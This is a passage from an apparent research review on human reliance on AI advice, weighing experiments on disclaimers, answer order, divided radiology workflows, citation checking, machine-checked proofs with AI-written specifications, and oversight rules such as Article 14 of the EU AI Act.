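Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three aids for users of language models. The 400 participants, all American adults, answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

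One group saw the advice unaltered. Another saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with red and pink highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
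|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer, highlights and implied answers all reduced overreliance. Highlights and implied answers also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, although that increase could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer appeared to reduce both overreliance and the rejection of correct advice, and its effect on Bo and colleagues' overall measure of appropriate reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

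Surprisingly, the simplest aid did best, even though a disclaimer that is the same on every answer gives no clue to which answers are wrong. It can help only by making people examine the advice more carefully. The result may also have been due to chance. The researchers compared each of the three aids with plain advice on the logic questions and on three versions of the jar measure, and only this one of the 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement in appropriate reliance. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ measurably between groups.

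In the jar task, no aid clearly improved discrimination. People given implied answers had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many didn't. Only 67 percent of them moved at all toward advice that would have helped them, compared with 91 percent of people given plain advice. The people given implied answers also spent much longer on the task.

Highlights were the least popular aid, and people who saw them rated the advice as less accurate. The highlights may also have misled participants, who could not tell whether a highlighted word marked a doubtful fact or only a choice of phrasing. A model can give a word a low probability because several other words would have worked equally well.

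Blanchard and colleagues found in their 2026 review that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they considered. In one of the studies they cover, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day, but a ten-minute experiment like Bo and colleagues' cannot show this.

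More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and others in which people read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. These descriptions improved appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. An auditor could use such a description to decide which estimates to examine, but someone has to discover where the AI tends to fail first.

### Making people think first

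Explanations and warnings don't help a user who barely looks at them. Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by requiring some effort, for example by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. The best-known test is an experiment on nutrition decisions by Buçinca and others (2021). According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong predictions but also on right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its design by asking users may pick a less effective one.

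That experiment predates ChatGPT, but Bo and colleagues tested a more recent form of cognitive forcing, implied answers, and found a similar drawback. The comparison may understate the effect of forcing because every participant had already answered alone before seeing any advice, which Bo and colleagues point out is itself a way of making people think.

Xu and colleagues tested that step directly by varying when participants saw the AI's answer. Half of the participants judged each image before seeing the answer. The others saw the answer immediately, made a decision, and then reconsidered that decision with the answer hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in the two groups, for both laypeople and physicians.

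The researchers nevertheless warn against showing the AI's answer first, because it seemed to make more people deferential. The share of deferential people rose by 8.4 percentage points on average among laypeople, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among physicians given written explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, so 19 points is only about four people. As described above, the measure also counts people as deferential when they simply did not know the answer.

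Other research favors early advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Someone who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it against good advice as well as bad. Thinking first therefore protects people from the AI's errors at some risk of preserving their own, and which order is better will depend on who makes more of them. (Whether an employer should require one order is a question about how to organize the work.)

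Zewe describes a possible compromise in which users give their own diagnosis before the AI points out other conditions to consider. This might make the advice feel less like a contradiction. The skin-lesion study did not test this approach. One reason to test it before relying on it is that the radiologists often adopted a wrong diagnosis when it was at the top of a list.

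## How can work be organized around outputs that are hard to check?

An employer can decide when professionals see an AI's answer, which cases they handle themselves, how far they may change an output, and what evidence must come with it. These decisions can reduce the harm from poor calibration even if nobody becomes better at spotting errors.

### Who answers first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's answer before giving their own with physicians who answered first. The 70 American physicians, nearly all internal medicine specialists, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases and suggest next steps. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator. Those who answered first did so with the help of medical databases or Google, then pasted their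 answers into the system, read its response and could revise. The system also listed where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and gave a critique of each diagnosis.

Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 percent on average. Those who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's answer and 82 percent afterwards. The three-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a gap of ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect treatment, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The scores do not support the idea that committing to an answer first leads to better decisions.

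They also don't show that either group became better at telling right advice from wrong. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so physicians could have gained about ten points by copying it. Among those who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI but fell in 12. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the case a second time.

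An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary version of GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the difference. But 32 percent of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 percent of participants in the newer trial, so experience may also have helped.

Having physicians answer first is usually meant to keep their judgment independent of the AI's, but in this trial it also let their answers influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time if the physician had pasted them in first, and 3 percent of the time if not. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answer did not always prevent this. A physician who finds her own diagnoses on the AI's list may mistake them for independent confirmation, when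 the AI has partly repeated what she typed. Software could avoid this problem by generating the AI's answer before the AI receives hers, and hiding it until she has submitted her own.

Xu and colleagues likewise found similar final accuracy under both orders when people judged skin lesions. An employer may still want people to answer first, because it needs a record of their answers without the AI to calculate RAIR and RSR and find out whether its staff reject the right outputs. The extra step seems to take little time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added about a minute to cases that took 10 or 11 minutes, and that difference could be due to chance.

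### Dividing the work

A hospital could also stop asking radiologists and AI the same question. The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol proposed this in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three versions:

- The AI prepares the patient's history from medical records, and the radiologist interprets the image.
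- The radiologist interprets the image, and the AI drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, Rajpurkar and Topol argue that combining the work of radiologists and AI can lead to both automation neglect and automation bias. If the work is divided so that radiologists never see the AI's opinion, they can't give it too little or too much weight. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations for chest X-rays also favored having radiologists and AI work mostly separately. But nobody has shown that hospitals get better results this way, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs to find out.

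In the first version, the radiologist still relies on the AI. If its summary of the patient's history omits an earlier cancer, nothing in the summary will alert her. A drafted report is easier to check because she can compare it with what she has just seen in the image.

Letting the AI decide cases alone also hides its errors. If it clears an X-ray as normal and nobody looks at the image, a missed tumor may be discovered only when the patient falls ill. Radiologists can reread a random sample of the cleared images, but the sample has to be large. If they find no misses, they can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below about 3 divided by the number of images they reread. To show that the AI missed something in fewer than one in 1,000 cleared images, they would therefore have to reread about 3,000 without finding a miss, and they might have to start again after a software update.

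Responsibility is another obstacle. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, describes an article whose four authors expect AI to work autonomously in some areas of medicine by 2030. (Two of them have commercial interests in autonomous care.) But regulation and liability rules assume that a human supervises the AI, and no payment category exists for care without a clinician. If an AI misses a tumor in an image that no physician read, the patient has no physician to ask for an explanation. A hospital could accept responsibility for the system it chose, but it would need good evidence for that choice.

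Dividing work into stages can also introduce errors. *Beyond autonomy*, a perspective article that opposes fully autonomous medical AI, cites a Stanford study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 77.4 to 67.7 percent when researchers combined the best individual AI agents. That result concerns AI systems working with each other, but it is a reason to test a whole workflow rather than assume that good components will work well together.

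Everett and colleagues list loss of skill among the risks of relying on AI. Junior radiologists learn what healthy lungs look like by reading many normal X-rays, which are the ones an AI would take over first. Senior radiologists could also get out of practice and be less able to step in when the AI fails. Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal can accommodate this concern. In one of their examples, a trauma center has the AI go first overnight and the doctor go first when teaching trainees. A hospital could also send radiologists a random share of the easy cases without showing them the AI's verdict. This would keep them in practice and also serve as the audit, but the hospital would save less time.

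### Letting people adjust the output

Professionals may accept an AI's output more readily if they can change it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and paid them for accuracy. Participants chose the algorithm much more often if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. How much they could modify them made little difference, which suggests that they wanted some control but not necessarily a lot. Participants who could modify the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the algorithm, which forecast better than they did.

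Being allowed to adjust an output doesn't help anyone recognize when it is wrong. Suppose an audit firm lets its auditor move the model's estimate of 42 million euros up or down by 2 million, and the estimate is off by more than that. If she moves it in the right direction with probability *p*, the average change in the error, in millions, is

2 × (1 − *p*) − 2 × *p* = 2 − 4*p*

If she is right about the direction half the time, her adjustments leave the average error unchanged. If she is right 60 percent of the time, they reduce it by 0.4 million. If the estimate was already correct, any adjustment makes it worse.

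A tight limit that stops her from spoiling a good estimate also prevents her from correcting a bad one. If the true figure were 30 million, she could only reduce the error from 12 million to 10 million. Some of Allegheny's faulty risk scores were more than 12 points too low, so screeners limited to two-point changes could not have corrected them. A firm that limits adjustments should therefore also let people reject an output completely.

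Letting professionals make small changes to an algorithm's output suits numerical estimates best. A lawyer, for example, can't slightly adjust a conclusion that a clause is enforceable. If an employer allows small changes mainly to make the algorithm more acceptable, professionals may also feel responsible for results they could hardly influence.

### Source passages and error rates

Some outputs, like the highlighted maze, come in a form that is quick to check. For a legal claim, that form is a link to the supporting passage in the judgment. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when an AI supplied sources.

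A lawyer can easily confirm that a case exists, but deciding whether the judgment means what the AI claims takes longer. Software has a similar difficulty. In a 2026 benchmark by Liu and others, cited by Williams, AI systems searched legal briefs for planted errors. They reliably found invented cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. The best system found 83 percent of the errors, but more than half of the citations it flagged contained no error.

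Such a detector could still save time. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, six of them wrong, and the detector flags five of the six along with ten correct ones. The lawyer reads 15 passages instead of 100 but misses one wrong citation. If a court can penalize her for a single fabricated case, she may check all 100 anyway.

She could use published error rates to decide where to spend her time. Suppose an AI tool misquotes 2 percent of the passages it cites and misstates 20 percent of the holdings (what the court decided), and each check takes ten minutes. In an hour, she would find an average of 0.12 errors by checking quotations, or 1.2 by checking holdings. A single overall error rate for the tool would not show this difference.

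Few such figures exist. One study that Williams cites found that general-purpose language models gave wrong answers to 58 to 82 percent of questions about case law. In another, commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries. Because these figures go out of date quickly, Williams wants regularly updated public tests, along with software that lets firms test tools on their own confidential documents. Both would be expensive, partly because lawyers disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

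Lawyers have good estimates of software's error rates for one task, finding relevant documents before a trial. Each side may have to search a huge collection, and software can do much of the sorting. Lawyers label a sample by hand and use it to estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found and what share of its selections were relevant. Courts have accepted this method for over a decade. It works because the collection is fixed and experts can label a sample at reasonable cost, neither of which is true of a newly drafted legal argument.

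### Machine-checked proofs

Software engineers can sometimes get a much stronger guarantee from formal verification. This involves writing a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and then proving that the program meets it for every permitted input. A separate program, the proof checker, tests each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because the checker will reject an invalid proof however plausible it looks. The engineer has to trust the checker, which is a small program, but not the AI.

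Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. They are opaque to human readers and too long for any engineer to read, but engineers don't need to read them because a computer can verify them completely.

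According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries. They guarantee that each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, in a modeled computing environment. This doesn't establish that the software is correct, because a library that unpacked a compressed file into the wrong text without crashing could still meet the specification.

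OpenNET reports that the specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on generated inputs to see whether it fails, rather than from Claude. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that those tests had missed. Taking specifications from existing tests avoids some of the risk of letting an AI decide what to prove, but it limits the proofs to properties that someone had already thought to test.

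The risk is greater when an AI writes the specification too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes researchers asking an AI to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. But the AI's translation made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable, and a proof checker would have accepted the proof.

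A specification can also be too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the example of a required property defined as true of every number. Any program meets that requirement, so proving it achieves nothing. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, cite a study in which an AI translated graduate-level mathematical statements into a formal language. Of the translations, 89.5 percent compiled, but only 60.5 percent faithfully expressed the original.

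People therefore still have to review the specification, which is usually far shorter than the proof. The review is easiest when an accepted version already exists. When Anthropic used AI agents to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, software confirmed that the statement the agents had proved matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Most programs, however, have no agreed statement of what they should do.

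Many professional judgments also lack one. A proof could show that the auditor's model applied the firm's formula correctly to every loan, which would rule out one source of error in the 42 million, but not that the formula's assumptions about future defaults are right.

### What the rules require

Lawmakers and professional bodies have mostly relied on human review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include some tools for hiring, lending and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret and override their outputs, and stay aware of automation bias.

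These requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gained time for itself.

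In Skitka's experiment, training people about automation bias reduced only commission errors. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. It also doesn't mention excessive distrust, so an overseer who dismisses nearly every output could satisfy the provision on automation bias and still reject most of the system's good advice.

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition the Food and Drug Administration applies is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Tools that don't allow this review can still be sold as regulated devices. Software that analyzes medical images can't use the exemption, so the condition matters mainly for tools that work with records and text.

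The experiments give little reason to think that reading the basis for a recommendation reliably helps clinicians catch errors. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, medical students did worse on wrong recommendations when they could read the AI's reasoning. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, physicians double-counted a dipstick result that the AI had already used. The condition would protect patients better if the basis were something a clinician could check quickly, such as a guideline passage that settles the question.

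The main national guidance for American lawyers is an opinion the American Bar Association issued in 2024. It advises them to understand what an AI tool can and cannot do, and to verify its output, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. But if a lawyer tests a tool on 20 documents and finds no errors, its error rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

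New York's model rule, which judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, also requires people who use AI to review their filings carefully and ensure that they contain no fabricated cases or statutes. A lawyer can do this by looking up every citation. But people don't always check, even when they can. Williams describes a Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed fabricated material despite the firm's written policy requiring verification.

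Careful review is much harder if it includes finding what the AI left out. Williams suggests that when verification would take a lot of work, a lawyer could do the task without AI, use AI only for the parts she can check, or verify everything anyway. The lawyer could also check what she can and accept the remaining risk, though that might leave her liable. People who represent themselves in court have the same duties as lawyers wherever a judge has adopted the rule, and Williams found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-written legal documents.
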